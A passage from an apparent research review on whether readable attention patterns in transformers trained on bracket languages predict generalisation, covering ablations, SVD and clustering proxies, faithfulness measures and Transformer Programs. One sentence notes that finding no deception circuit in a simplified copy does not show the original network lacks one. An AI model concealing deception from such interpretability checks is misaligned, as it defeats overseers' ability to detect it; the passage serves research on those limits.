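In the main experiment, generalisation tracked the balance of a network's attention rather than its readability. Uniform attention, for example, is perfectly balanced but fails Wen and colleagues' standard of interpretability. The result does not show whether readable networks generalise better or worse than unreadable ones, because the researchers did not score each network on how stack-like it was and compare that score with its accuracy on long strings. That comparison would not have been very informative for these networks, because the fixed first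 layer did not pass on positions and so none of them could have been strictly stack-like on all strings. The experiment explains why some unreadable networks generalise better than others, but it does not include readable ones.

### What happens when the readable connection is cut

Even a perfectly stack-like attention plot might be irrelevant to how a network makes its predictions. Wen and colleagues trained networks to copy bracket strings, and in some of them the attention appeared to pick out closing brackets, which is of no use for copying. The networks could copy without attention because each layer also passes on the vector already at each position.

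Sharma and colleagues tested whether attention that looks like a stack actually functions as one. Their main networks had two layers, one head, learned position encodings and vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. They learned Dyck-(20, 10) from strings of 22 to 512 tokens. In the networks with 64-number vectors, the second layer gave between about 0.98 and 0.997 of its attention to the opening bracket at the top of the stack, compared with 0.013 under uniform attention. The first layer's attention was diffuse. The second layer's pattern was already strong after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps, when accuracy was also near its maximum.

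The researchers then cut the connection by setting the attention score for the top of the stack to minus infinity, so that softmax gave that position no weight. They changed nothing else. In four harder languages, with 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18, this lowered accuracy on distant closing brackets by 0.967 on average. Cutting a randomly chosen connection lowered it by only 0.014.

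Subtracting the drop from the original accuracy leaves 4.6% for the language with 20 types, 3.3% for the one with 30, and 2.2% and 2.7% for the two with 40. Guessing would give 5% with 20 types, 3.3% with 30 and 2.5% with 40. Without the one connection that a reader would pick out of the attention plot, these networks had practically no information about which bracket to close.

A second experiment located the step at which this information arrives. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activations at the position where the network makes its prediction. Restoring them before the second layer's attention produced no recovery, while restoring them afterwards recovered the correct prediction every time. They point out that the complete recovery is inevitable, since the restored vector determines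 the rest of the calculation. The lack of recovery before attention is the informative result, because it means the bracket type had not yet reached that position.

### Whether these networks use depth

Sharma and colleagues emphasise a contrast between stack-like attention and depth. A probe could estimate depth from the activations of a base network, with a correlation of 0.67 between estimated and true depth. But when the researchers removed the directions that the probe used, accuracy in the harder languages did not fall. They found much the same for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Removing the two directions most closely aligned with the distance probe did not reduce accuracy, whereas removing two random directions reduced it by 0.197 on average.

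If these networks ignored depth, they could not be running Yao and colleagues' algorithm, in which the second layer finds the top of the stack by matching depths. However, in an experiment reported in the appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by a probe from the queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its scores. The share of attention on the top of the stack then fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that attention probably does use depth to select positions.

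The two results are compatible if the directions were removed at different points in the network. In the hand-built network, depth matters only until the second layer has found the right bracket. After that, the network needs only the bracket's type. The researchers fitted their probes to the output of the final block. If they also removed the directions there, which their description suggests but does not state outright, attention had already used depth, and there is no reason to expect a drop. The result for queries and keys is also uncertain, because the paper reports no comparison with random directions for it. Removing 8 to 32 directions from such small vectors could be damaging whatever those directions encode.

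### Accuracy without an opaque rival

Long-distance accuracy was at least 0.994 on the sets of longer and deeper strings. Both sets seem to have been new only to the probes, so this result is probably not strong evidence that readable networks can generalise. The 288 deeper strings reach a depth of at least 8, and the networks had trained on a language with a depth limit of 10.

Sharma and colleagues also have no opaque networks to compare with the readable ones. The closest case is one network that reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in its first layer instead of its second, which they leave as an open question. They found a similar exception among four networks trained on simple English sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. Cutting the second layer's connection from verb to subject reduced three of the networks to chance accuracy, but the fourth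 had divided the job between its two layers. These exceptions show that random starting weights can change where the readable step happens, but not whether an unreadable solution would have generalised better.

### Tree-like computation

Structure can be found in a network's vectors as well as in plots of its attention weights. The tree score that Murty and colleagues used on English sentences depends on how much the vectors for a phrase change when the network cannot attend to the rest of the sentence. If they hardly change, the network is building the phrase from its own parts, and a procedure that combines smaller phrases into larger ones approximates the network well.

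The most tree-like networks, which also generalised best, had an intermediate number of layers. Murty and colleagues also found that networks could learn to generalise long after their accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving. Two networks that are equally accurate in distribution may therefore be at different stages of learning, and a readable network could look like a poor generaliser because its training ended too soon.

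This is evidence that a certain kind of simplicity goes with better generalisation, but it is weaker evidence that readability does. A good tree score means that some tree-shaped procedure fits the network well. A person would still have to work out what the procedure computes at each step. The link between the score and generalisation also comes from English sentences, so it may not hold for brackets.

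### Scoring 270 networks on both

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets, all of one type, was acceptable. They scored each network on a readable attention pattern and on its behaviour with unfamiliar strings. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or merely by comparing the two totals.

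The test strings, such as `())(`, had as many opening as closing brackets but were incorrectly nested. A network that checks nesting would reject them, while one that only compares the totals would accept them. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but some rejected nearly all the test strings and 66 accepted every one.

To assess interpretability, Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the end of the string, where the network classifies it. At some positions in an incorrectly nested string, the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In some heads, the attention weights cleanly separated these violations from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions.

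Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings, so nearly all of these readable networks applied the nesting rule more often than not. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. Li and colleagues note that this is consistent with the proof that nearly uniform attention can also check nesting. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned to check nesting.

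The threshold of one half is low. Only 28 of the 270 networks rejected at least 90% of the test strings, so a hierarchical head is better evidence that a network tends towards nesting than that it handles nesting reliably.

A more serious worry is that the training settings explain both properties. Two-layer networks were the most likely to check nesting, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also had a strong effect. Li and colleagues therefore compared how well different kinds of information ranked held-back networks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, but the numbers of layers and heads and the amount of weight decay together scored 0.95. When they instead held back every network with a particular combination of layers and weight decay, the settings scored 0.54 and the hierarchical head 0.73. The attention pattern therefore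 contains information about generalisation that the settings do not supply, although it is far from decisive.

### A readable pattern that may not help

Li and colleagues then replaced all the attention in each network with uniform attention. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the test strings was large and depended on the kind of head. Networks with heads that always favour violations became worse at rejecting incorrectly nested strings. The more common kind of head, which the researchers call sign-matching, favours violations only if the last token of the string is one, and otherwise favours the remaining positions. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting incorrectly nested strings.

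On this account, a readable attention pattern can be a sign that a network generalises well even though the pattern itself makes generalisation worse. The claim that readable networks generalise worse would then be false across the population of networks, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the pattern is what makes these networks generalise well.

However, this finding depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar test strings. When the researchers instead classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had done to predict generalisation, removing the attention patterns tended to reduce accuracy for both kinds of head. It is therefore doubtful that the heads used for prediction generally reduce their networks' accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings, which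 may explain part of the difference between the two results.

A repeat of the study used 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Networks with a head that attends to the main auxiliary verb were more likely to generalise by sentence structure than by word order. However, removing this readable pattern from those heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the pattern was neither harmful nor necessary in these networks.

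These results may not apply to brackets of several types. With one type, a network never needs to find the top of the stack, so the readable pattern differs from the one Ebrahimi and colleagues observed. "Generalisation" also has a narrower meaning here. Counting fits the training data, so a network that counts has failed only by not learning the rule the researchers intended. The test strings were no longer or deeper than the training strings. Within these limits, the more readable networks generalised better.

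### Why the patterns differ between studies

The three studies that trained networks to predict brackets disagree about how common stack-like attention is. They also used very different languages.

| Study | Bracket types | Depth limit | Training length | Position encoding | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 1–4 | None | 2–50 | Not specified | Stack-like with a starting symbol |
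| Wen and colleagues | 2 | 4 | Under 28 | None or linear | Varied, seldom stack-like |
| Sharma and colleagues, main networks | 20 | 10 | 22–512 | Learned | Stack-like |

The number of bracket types could matter because uniform attention takes up a lot of space in a network's vectors. The hand-built version uses a separate direction for every combination of type and depth, or 8 for Dyck-(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck-(20, 10). Wen and colleagues' networks had vectors of 50 numbers, which easily fit 8 directions. Sharma and colleagues' networks had vectors of at most 64 numbers, too few to keep 200 directions fully separate. Trained networks can fit in more directions by letting them overlap, but the signals then interfere with one another. Stack-like attention takes up far less space, so training may favour it in small networks with many bracket types.

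This is a hypothesis, and the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. Wen and colleagues tried three bracket types and a depth limit of 8, and attention still varied widely, but those languages would need at most 24 directions. The hypothesis also does not explain the stack-like attention in Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks. Those networks used vectors of 256 numbers, and strings of 50 tokens with four bracket types would need no more than 100 directions.

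The length of the training strings is a better candidate for that case. A string of fewer than 28 tokens contains at most 13 matched pairs. If each pair leaves behind 1% of an open bracket's signal, the total is at most 13%, and the network will probably still predict correctly. In a string of 512 tokens, the same remainders could add up to more than twice an open bracket's signal. Many imprecise attention patterns therefore work on short training strings but would fail on long ones. Training on long strings should leave less variety, though the remaining patterns need not be stack-like, since carefully balanced attention would also work.

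Position encoding seems to matter less for the attention pattern. Wen and colleagues found nearly the same variation with and without it. But it does limit length generalisation. Sharma and colleagues' networks use learned encodings, so they would probably fail on strings much longer than 512 tokens, however good their attention was.

### Why the accuracies are hard to compare

Some of the apparent disagreement about generalisation comes from the scoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues' 59% on their longest strings with two bracket types and Sharma and colleagues' 99.4% may be closer than they look, because a network that is right at 99.5% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 56% of 114-token strings entirely right. Wen and colleagues' 97%, by contrast, can make a network look better than it is, because it includes the easy closing brackets that come immediately after their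 partners. In their training distribution, an opening bracket is immediately followed by its partner at least about half the time, so a network could be wrong on up to 6% of the harder cases and still reach 97% overall.

Differences in the depth tests matter just as much. Sharma and colleagues stayed within the depths that their networks had trained on. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted accuracy up to a depth of 20, which training strings of at most 50 tokens can reach but rarely do. With two bracket types, the accuracy of the version with the starting symbol fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. The latter figure is close to the 75% that Friedman and colleagues' networks reached on strings deeper than any in their training language. So far, networks with readable attention have not generalised reliably to much greater depths, but the version without the starting symbol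 did far worse, falling from about 38% at depth 10 to complete failure beyond depth 20.

A direct test would hold all of this constant. Wen and colleagues' forty random starts already produced networks with the same architecture, training data and in-distribution accuracy but widely differing attention. Plotting the attention weight each network gives to the top of the stack against its accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 tokens would show whether the more readable networks do worse. The networks would need a position encoding that extends to such lengths, so that they can all implement a strictly stack-like solution.

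## Simplified copies of a trained network on unfamiliar strings

Interpreting a simplified proxy instead of the original network makes sense only if the proxy behaves like the network. In a study released in December 2023 and published in 2024, Friedman and colleagues tested whether such proxies still do so on unfamiliar strings.

The researchers trained networks with two layers, one attention head per layer and a width of 32 on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), using three random starts. These networks were nearly perfect on unseen structures but only about 75% accurate on more deeply nested strings. The researchers asked whether copies simple enough to read would succeed and fail on the same strings as the originals.

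### Three ways to simplify attention

All three simplifications change how a head decides where to attend. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which a set of vectors extends furthest. To apply it, one runs the network on training strings, collects the head's keys and stacks them as the rows of a matrix K. The decomposition is

K = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions at right angles to one another. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the keys extend along each direction. If V_r contains only the r strongest directions, each key k becomes

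k̃ = V_r V_rᵀ k

The queries are reduced in the same way, and the copy computes its attention scores from the reduced keys and queries. The rest of the network is unchanged. With only two or three directions left, a person can plot every key and look for a pattern.

SVD finds the r directions that preserve the most of the total squared length of the keys in the sample, but it doesn't account for how the network uses those keys. It therefore drops a direction that contributes little to this total before one that contributes more, even when only the first affects a prediction.

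Clustering simplifies the keys and queries further. An algorithm sorts the sampled keys into a small number of groups and records each group's average, called its centre. The copy then replaces every key with the nearest centre, and does the same for queries. With 16 groups of each, a table of 256 numbers would contain every attention score the head could produce.

One-hot attention does not change the queries and keys. It gives a weight of one to the highest-scoring position and zero to all others, so a reader needs to know only which position scored highest. Unlike SVD and clustering, it does not depend on a sample of strings. It suits only heads that already concentrate their attention. A head that computes depth by averaging over the whole prefix, as the first layer does in both hand-built networks, could no longer compute it.

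### Two measures of faithfulness

Friedman and colleagues measured how closely the copies matched the originals in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions p and q by way of their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches 0.69 if they do not overlap. The other measure, "same prediction", is how often the copy and the original give the same answer.

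The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the original assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two closing brackets, and the copy assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is about 0.06, but both predict the same bracket. If the original instead assigns 0.51 and 0.49, and the copy assigns 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0002, but they predict different brackets.

Neither measure takes the correct answer into account. This hardly matters on unseen structures, where the original is almost always right, so nearly every disagreement is a mistake by the copy. On deeper strings, the original is wrong about a quarter of the time, and a copy could disagree with it in all those cases and be at least as accurate. Low faithfulness on deep strings therefore does not by itself show that the copy generalises worse, and its accuracy has to be checked too.

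### Copies on new structures and greater depths

An SVD copy with only four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original network's predictions on strings with seen structures, but not on strings with unseen structures. Copies made by clustering showed similar gaps. A researcher who tested either kind of copy only on seen structures would have overestimated how faithful it was.

However, "out-of-distribution" is a misleading name for this result, because the strings with unseen structures are the ones that resemble fresh samples from the training distribution. The four-dimensional copy therefore differs from the original even on typical strings from that distribution. The experiment is a good warning against checking a copy on short, familiar strings, but a fresh random sample from the training distribution would have revealed the problem.

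The results for depth are harder to explain away, because the training distribution contains no string deeper than 10. At depths of 11 and 12, the original network still succeeded but a copy with eight dimensions failed, even though four dimensions were enough to match the original on structures seen in training. The network had learned something that extends slightly beyond its training data, and the simplification removed it.

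Clustering could have the same effect. Suppose the sampled keys form one group for each depth from 1 to 10. Depth 11 has no group, so the copy must assign a key from that depth to the nearest centre, perhaps the one for depth 10. The copy then cannot distinguish the two depths, even if the original network can.

One-hot attention had the opposite effect and made the network slightly more accurate on deep strings, plausibly because it stops other brackets from interfering. Suppose the top of the stack is a square bracket that receives 40% of the attention, while two round brackets receive 30% each. The average then contains more "round" than "square", and the network may predict the wrong type. One-hot attention retrieves only the square bracket. It can correct such errors whenever the right position has the highest score but too little of the weight. Each corrected error lowers the copy's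 measured faithfulness, because the copy's prediction then differs from the original network's.

### Strong directions and weak ones

Friedman and colleagues think the SVD copies probably failed because the strongest directions carry coarse features of a string, such as whether the depth is odd or even, while generalisation relies on weaker directions.

The parity of the depth rules out about half of the wrong answers. After `([{}`, the depth is 2, and the three opening brackets raised it to 1, 2 and 3. Only the `[` has an even depth, so parity alone identifies the top of the stack. After `([{<>}`, the depth and the top of the stack are the same, but the `<` raised the depth to 4, which is also even. The network needs more than parity to choose between the `[` and the `<`.

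An invented example shows how a weak direction can decide which bracket receives the most attention. Suppose the query at the end of `([{<>}` is (5, 1), where the first number represents parity and the second is a finer measure of depth. The key of `[` is (5, 1), the key of `<` is (5, −1), and the keys of `(` and `{`, the opening brackets at odd depths, are both (−5, 0).

| Opening bracket | Depth | Score with both directions | Score with the strong direction only |
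|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | −25 | −25 |
| `[` | 2 | 26 | 25 |
| `{` | 3 | −25 | −25 |
| `<` | 4 | 24 | 25 |

With both directions, softmax gives `[` about 88% of the weight among the opening brackets. Without the weak direction, `[` and `<` tie, and any preference for recent brackets would favour the wrong one. No bracket ties with `[` in `([{}`, so the copy would do as well as the original there. In long strings, brackets have more chances to open and close two levels above the current depth, which may partly explain why the copies did worse on them.

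The parity of the depth is also unusually easy to compute. Every bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is even at even positions and odd at odd ones. A network with a position encoding can therefore compute the parity from the position alone.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which easy features dominate a network's internal activations. The researchers trained a simple network to output two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard non-linear one, and it learned both perfectly. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, even though both outputs were yes-or-no answers.

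One cause was the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and these then account for more of the variance in their representations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the difference. Another cause was that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and under several training methods.

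This makes the explanation for the bracket networks credible, since parity could be the easy feature and exact depth the hard one, but the explanation still rests on analogy. Confirming it would require restoring weak directions to an SVD copy one at a time and checking which ones bring back the correct predictions at depths 11 and 12.

### Copies of networks that complete code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that complete computer code. They trained the networks on Java, made copies with simplified attention, and compared the copies with the originals on Java and other programming languages.

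The most striking drop in agreement was on words that had already appeared earlier in the same code, such as variable names. When the researchers simplified one attention head, the copy agreed with the original on only 75% of these repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in other languages.

A network can predict a repeated word by finding its earlier occurrence and copying it, even if the word never appeared in training. The bracket task similarly requires the network to retrieve a particular earlier symbol. An attention head that does this plausibly needs fine distinctions between keys that a few strong directions cannot provide. If so, a simplification that looks harmless on average across all predictions could damage the mechanism that carries over to new languages.

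But some loss of agreement in an unfamiliar language would be unsurprising even if the copy had kept everything important. Networks are usually less certain of their predictions there, and a small disturbance can more easily change an uncertain prediction. Agreement in Java was also only 75%, so this head's copy was already a poor substitute in the language the network had learned.

### Fitting the copy to broader data

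The copies were, in effect, summaries of the network's activity on training strings. One could object that researchers should fit the copies to more varied strings, since the SVD might have kept the directions that matter at depth 11 if the sample had included deep strings.

A broader sample would help with features that are merely rare. Suppose a feature adds the same amount to the activations whenever it is present. Its variance is highest when it is present at half of the positions. At 1% of positions, the variance is only about 4% of that maximum, and at 30% it is 84%. A broader sample could therefore move a rare feature from the weak directions to the strong ones.

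Friedman and colleagues' reply concerns features that are weak for other reasons. They cite *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the study behind the experiments with easy and hard features. In one demonstration, keeping two principal components (directions of greatest variance) left a network's accuracy on the easy feature perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature remained at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Both features mattered equally for the task, so the hard one was not missing for lack of examples.

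The reply shows that broader data is not always enough, but it does not show that broader data would fail for brackets. One could test this by fitting the SVD to strings from Dyck-(20, 20) and counting how many dimensions the copy then needs at depths 11 and 12. The objection is weak for unseen structures, because the researchers fitted the copies to training strings from the same distribution as the fresh test strings. The copies still did badly because four dimensions kept too little of the sample.

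*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests refitting directly in larger language models. It studies two tools that describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Both are simplified proxies that researchers usually fit once and leave unchanged.

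Lim and colleagues argue that unfamiliar text rotates the set of directions that a network mainly uses, so the original dictionary no longer lines up with them. They compared that dictionary with one trained from scratch on the unfamiliar text and one mathematically realigned to it. Their measures included how much the network's output drops when the 32 most important features are removed, where a larger drop means that the dictionary captures features that matter. They also measured how much the network's prediction error changes when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The results below are for transcoders on GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

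| Unfamiliar text | Measure | Unchanged | Retrained | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer web pages | Drop in output (higher is better) | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.494 |
| Newer web pages | Change in error (lower is better) | 0.0281 | 0.0218 | 0.0167 |
| Financial filings | Drop in output | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.618 |
| Financial filings | Change in error | 0.0201 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Prompts that induce false answers | Drop in output | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.963 |
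| Prompts that induce false answers | Change in error | 0.0473 | 0.2763 | 0.0014 |

Retraining helped on the web pages and filings but made both measures worse on the prompts. Across two language models, both tools and all three kinds of text, it improved the drop in output in ten of twelve cases and the change in error in only six. New data is therefore an unreliable remedy on its own. However, the researchers retrained only on the unfamiliar text, while the objection proposed a broader mixture.

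Realignment did much better, but only partly because it lined up the directions. When Lim and colleagues used only the rotation that matches the dictionary to the new directions, the geometric mismatch on the prompts disappeared, but the drop in output fell only from 0.74 to 0.44. They also had to refit the individual features. The method also needs a sample of about 2,000 activations from the unfamiliar text. This is a serious obstacle to using a copy to predict what a network will do on inputs that nobody has thought to collect, though not to explaining how a network handles financial filings.

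### Mechanisms that matter only on unfamiliar strings

A network may also contain mechanisms that have no visible effect on familiar strings. Li and colleagues studied 270 networks that classify strings made of a single type of bracket. Some one-layer networks judged unfamiliar test strings by their first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the incorrect ones and the networks classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy.

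Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, someone who simplified such a network by keeping only what affects its behaviour on familiar strings could discard the rule and mispredict the network's behaviour on the test strings. A broader sample would reveal the rule if it included strings on which the network doesn't suppress it.

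Ablation has a similar weakness. When the researchers replaced all attention in these networks with uniform attention, the effects on accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. The effect on familiar strings is therefore little help in judging how much a network depends on its attention pattern for unfamiliar ones.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) goes further and states a theorem that no single simplified model can remain faithful to the original under every distribution. If one differs from the original on even a single input, it is unfaithful under a distribution concentrated on that input. The theorem does not establish how common such inputs are or whether they would occur in practice.

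*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification, which proves limits on a network's behaviour, to bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the part of GPT-2 it replaces when an adversary chooses the inputs. The gap was larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. A loose proof could have exaggerated the growth across layers, but the gap also grew on actual inputs that the researchers found through attacks. These are worst cases, so they do not contradict high average faithfulness on ordinary text.

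*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a simplified copy may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, and may be missing some of the original's mechanisms. Finding no deception circuit in the copy therefore does not establish that the original has none.

### From the copy to the network

The bracket experiments could be read as evidence that more readable networks generalise worse. The SVD copies are the strongest support for this reading, because they are themselves transformers. Multiplying the projection V_r V_rᵀ into the matrices that produce the queries and keys gives an ordinary network of the same size with different weights. On this reading, Friedman and colleagues compared two transformers and found that the more readable one fails at depths where the other succeeds.

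But the copy was not retrained. Its value vectors and MLP had been trained with attention scores based on all the original directions, and they were not adjusted when most of those directions were removed. A network that had four-dimensional queries and keys throughout training could have used them differently. Four dimensions leave room for a solution, since Yao and colleagues' hand-built second layer finds the top of the stack with three, two for depth and one for position and bracket direction. The failure of the four-dimensional copy therefore shows what this network loses when it keeps only its four strongest directions, but doesn't show what a network trained with four could have learned.

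The comparison also lacks a control. Most changes to the weights of a well-trained network make it worse, whether or not they make it easier to read. Blaming readability would require a second set of copies, distorted in ways that leave the network as hard to read as before but change its predictions on familiar strings as little as SVD does. If those copies did just as badly at depths 11 and 12, the damage would come from the loss of information in general. If they did better, something about the kind of simplicity that SVD imposes would be harmful.

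A fair comparison also requires the networks and their copies to be equally accurate on familiar strings, and they were not. The four-dimensional copy appeared to match the original network on structures seen in training but was less accurate on new strings from the training distribution. If a network is less accurate on familiar strings, its worse results on unfamiliar ones are not evidence of a trade-off between readability and generalisation.

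The result for one-hot attention also counts against the inference. One-hot attention is arguably the easiest of the three simplifications to read, since each position attends to exactly one other, but it slightly improved accuracy on deep strings. If the SVD copies were evidence that readability harms generalisation, this copy would be evidence that it helps. The effect depends on what a simplification removes. SVD removed distinctions the network needed at greater depths, whereas one-hot attention removed interference.

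Simplified copies could still help to test one version of the claim. Some networks may depend on only a few strong directions, so that a low-dimensional copy is faithful on every kind of string, while others may depend on many weak ones. Networks that depend on a few directions are easier to interpret by this method. They might generalise worse if weak directions usually carry the finer distinctions, or better if dependence on many weak directions is a sign that a network has learned a collection of special cases. Friedman and colleagues' three networks for each task are too few to tell, but a population like Li and colleagues' would be large enough. For each network, one would find the smallest number of dimensions at which the copy stays faithful on new strings like those used in training, then compare that number with the original network's accuracy on deeper strings.

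Friedman and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether interpretations based on tools like SVD can reliably predict what a network will do in new situations. *Position* (2026) makes the same criticism of explanations that researchers check only on the data that produced them.

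## Transformers trained to be discrete programs

A simplified copy of a trained transformer may fail because the rest of the network never adjusted to the simplification. Constraining the network from the start of training avoids this problem. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen constrain a transformer so that the trained network can be converted exactly into Python code. If readability lowers accuracy, the loss should appear in such networks.

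### From network to code

An ordinary transformer adds the output of every layer to the same vector, so different pieces of information overlap. A Transformer Program keeps them in separate variables. Its vector at each position starts with two variables, the token and the position, and every attention head and MLP appends one more. Each variable has k possible values, and the network stores it as k numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. For the small tasks discussed here, k equals the maximum input length.

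Each attention head selects three variables, a query, a key and a value, and has a table that pairs every query value with one key value. At each position, it finds the nearest position with the matching key and copies the value from there. If nothing matches, it copies from the start of the string. For example, if the query and key are both positions, and the table pairs 5 with 4, 6 with 5 and so on, the head copies the previous token. Friedman and colleagues imposed this one-hot attention on networks that were already trained, but here the rest of the network learns alongside it.

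Other heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one. Each MLP takes two variables and outputs a third, so a finite table describes it completely. Only the final classifier is not discrete. It scores each possible answer by adding up learned real-valued weights for the variables' current values, and the program outputs the answer with the highest score.

Gradient descent can only adjust choices that change gradually, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of the candidates. The weights come from a softmax over the candidates' scores divided by a "temperature". If two candidate variables have scores of 2 and 1, they get 58% and 42% of the weight at a temperature of 3, but at 0.01 the first gets practically all the weight. (This example leaves out the random noise that training adds to the scores.) Friedman, Wettig and Chen lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01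 during training, then keep only the top candidate for each choice.

### A learned test for mismatched brackets

In the bracket tasks, the network labels every prefix of a string as balanced, incomplete but still valid, or invalid. One learned program for two bracket types contains a small circuit that, in shortened form, works like this:

```
# Layer 1, attention: copy the previous token
# Layer 1, MLP: give each pair of neighbours a code
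def pair_code(previous, current):
    if previous + current in ["(}", "{)"]:
        return 13
    ...          # every other pair gets 0, 4 or 7

# Layer 2, attention: find the nearest position with this code
def wanted_code(position):
    return 4 if position == 3 else 13
```

In `({}(}`, the last bracket gets the code 13 because it is a `}` directly after a `(`. At later positions, the second-layer head finds the 13 and passes it on, so the classifier can keep labelling the string invalid. A reader can also see which errors the circuit misses. In `({}}`, the last bracket should have been `)`, but it directly follows a `}`, so it does not get the code 13, and some other part of the program has to catch the error.

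The code also shows why the program cannot handle longer strings. The learned rule for finding the previous token lists each position's predecessor separately and stops at position 15, whereas a person would write "position minus one", which works at any length. The exception at position 3 has no obvious purpose.

### Accuracy on strings like those in training

Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained Transformer Programs on seven small tasks and reported the share of individual output labels that were right. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the experiment and also measured how often the whole answer was right. They reported figures for the best of 240 networks per task.

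| Task | Labels right, 2023 | Labels right, 2026 | Whole answers right, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Count the values that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
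| Rank values by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |

All of these tests used strings that were not in the training set but came from the same distribution, and the bracket strings all had the same length. Lee and colleagues describe the bracket inputs as a start symbol and fifteen brackets. Only 32,768 such strings exist for one bracket type, so the 16,000 training strings of the original experiment would cover almost half of them. Many labels are also easy to predict, because about 70% of the prefixes in uniformly random strings of this kind are already invalid, and the right label never changes once a string has become invalid.

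Even so, the bracket programs are not correct. Lee and colleagues used a logical solver to search for inputs that a program gets wrong, and found some at the trained length for both bracket tasks. In one case, the program correctly labelled a prefix invalid and then labelled the next one incomplete but valid, which no correct algorithm would do.

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, though not on those that involve counting, for which the programs have a built-in operation. Friedman, Wettig and Chen then doubled the maximum input length and the number of different symbols from 8 to 16. Both kinds of network became somewhat less accurate on longer inputs and lost further accuracy with more symbols. The programs lost more, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. The bracket tasks cannot be the source of that gap, because they already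 had a length of 16 and have no further symbols to add.

The researchers trained a new network for each size, so the gap does not measure length generalisation. A Transformer Program could not pass a test on longer strings, because its tables stop at the maximum length, but standard networks with learned position encodings also fail such tests.

The constraint did little harm to performance on natural language tasks. At finding names in news articles, the Transformer Program had an F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. On four text classification tasks, the program was within one percentage point of the standard transformer on three of them and three points behind on the fourth. These models started from existing word vectors and trained on small datasets, so the comparison does not extend to large pretrained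 models.

### Limits of expression and limits of optimisation

A constrained network may do worse for two reasons. It may be unable to express the solution, meaning that no setting of its weights would compute it, or training may fail to find a setting that does. The first would be a limitation of readable networks themselves, while a better training method could remove the second.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear example of a limit on what a network can express. The researchers trained a successor to Transformer Programs in which each attention head copies a single number from one position. One task, simulating a spring, needs two earlier numbers at every step. One-layer networks with one head failed from all three random starts, while those with two heads succeeded from all three.

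The failures of Transformer Programs look different, because perfect hand-written programs exist for many of the tasks. Friedman, Wettig and Chen examined one such task, reversing a string of up to 16 tokens, for which two layers with one head each are enough. The first layer finds the end of the string, which gives its length, the MLP subtracts the current position from that length, and the second layer copies the token at the resulting position. When trained from random weights, such networks got only 23% to 24% of the tokens right.

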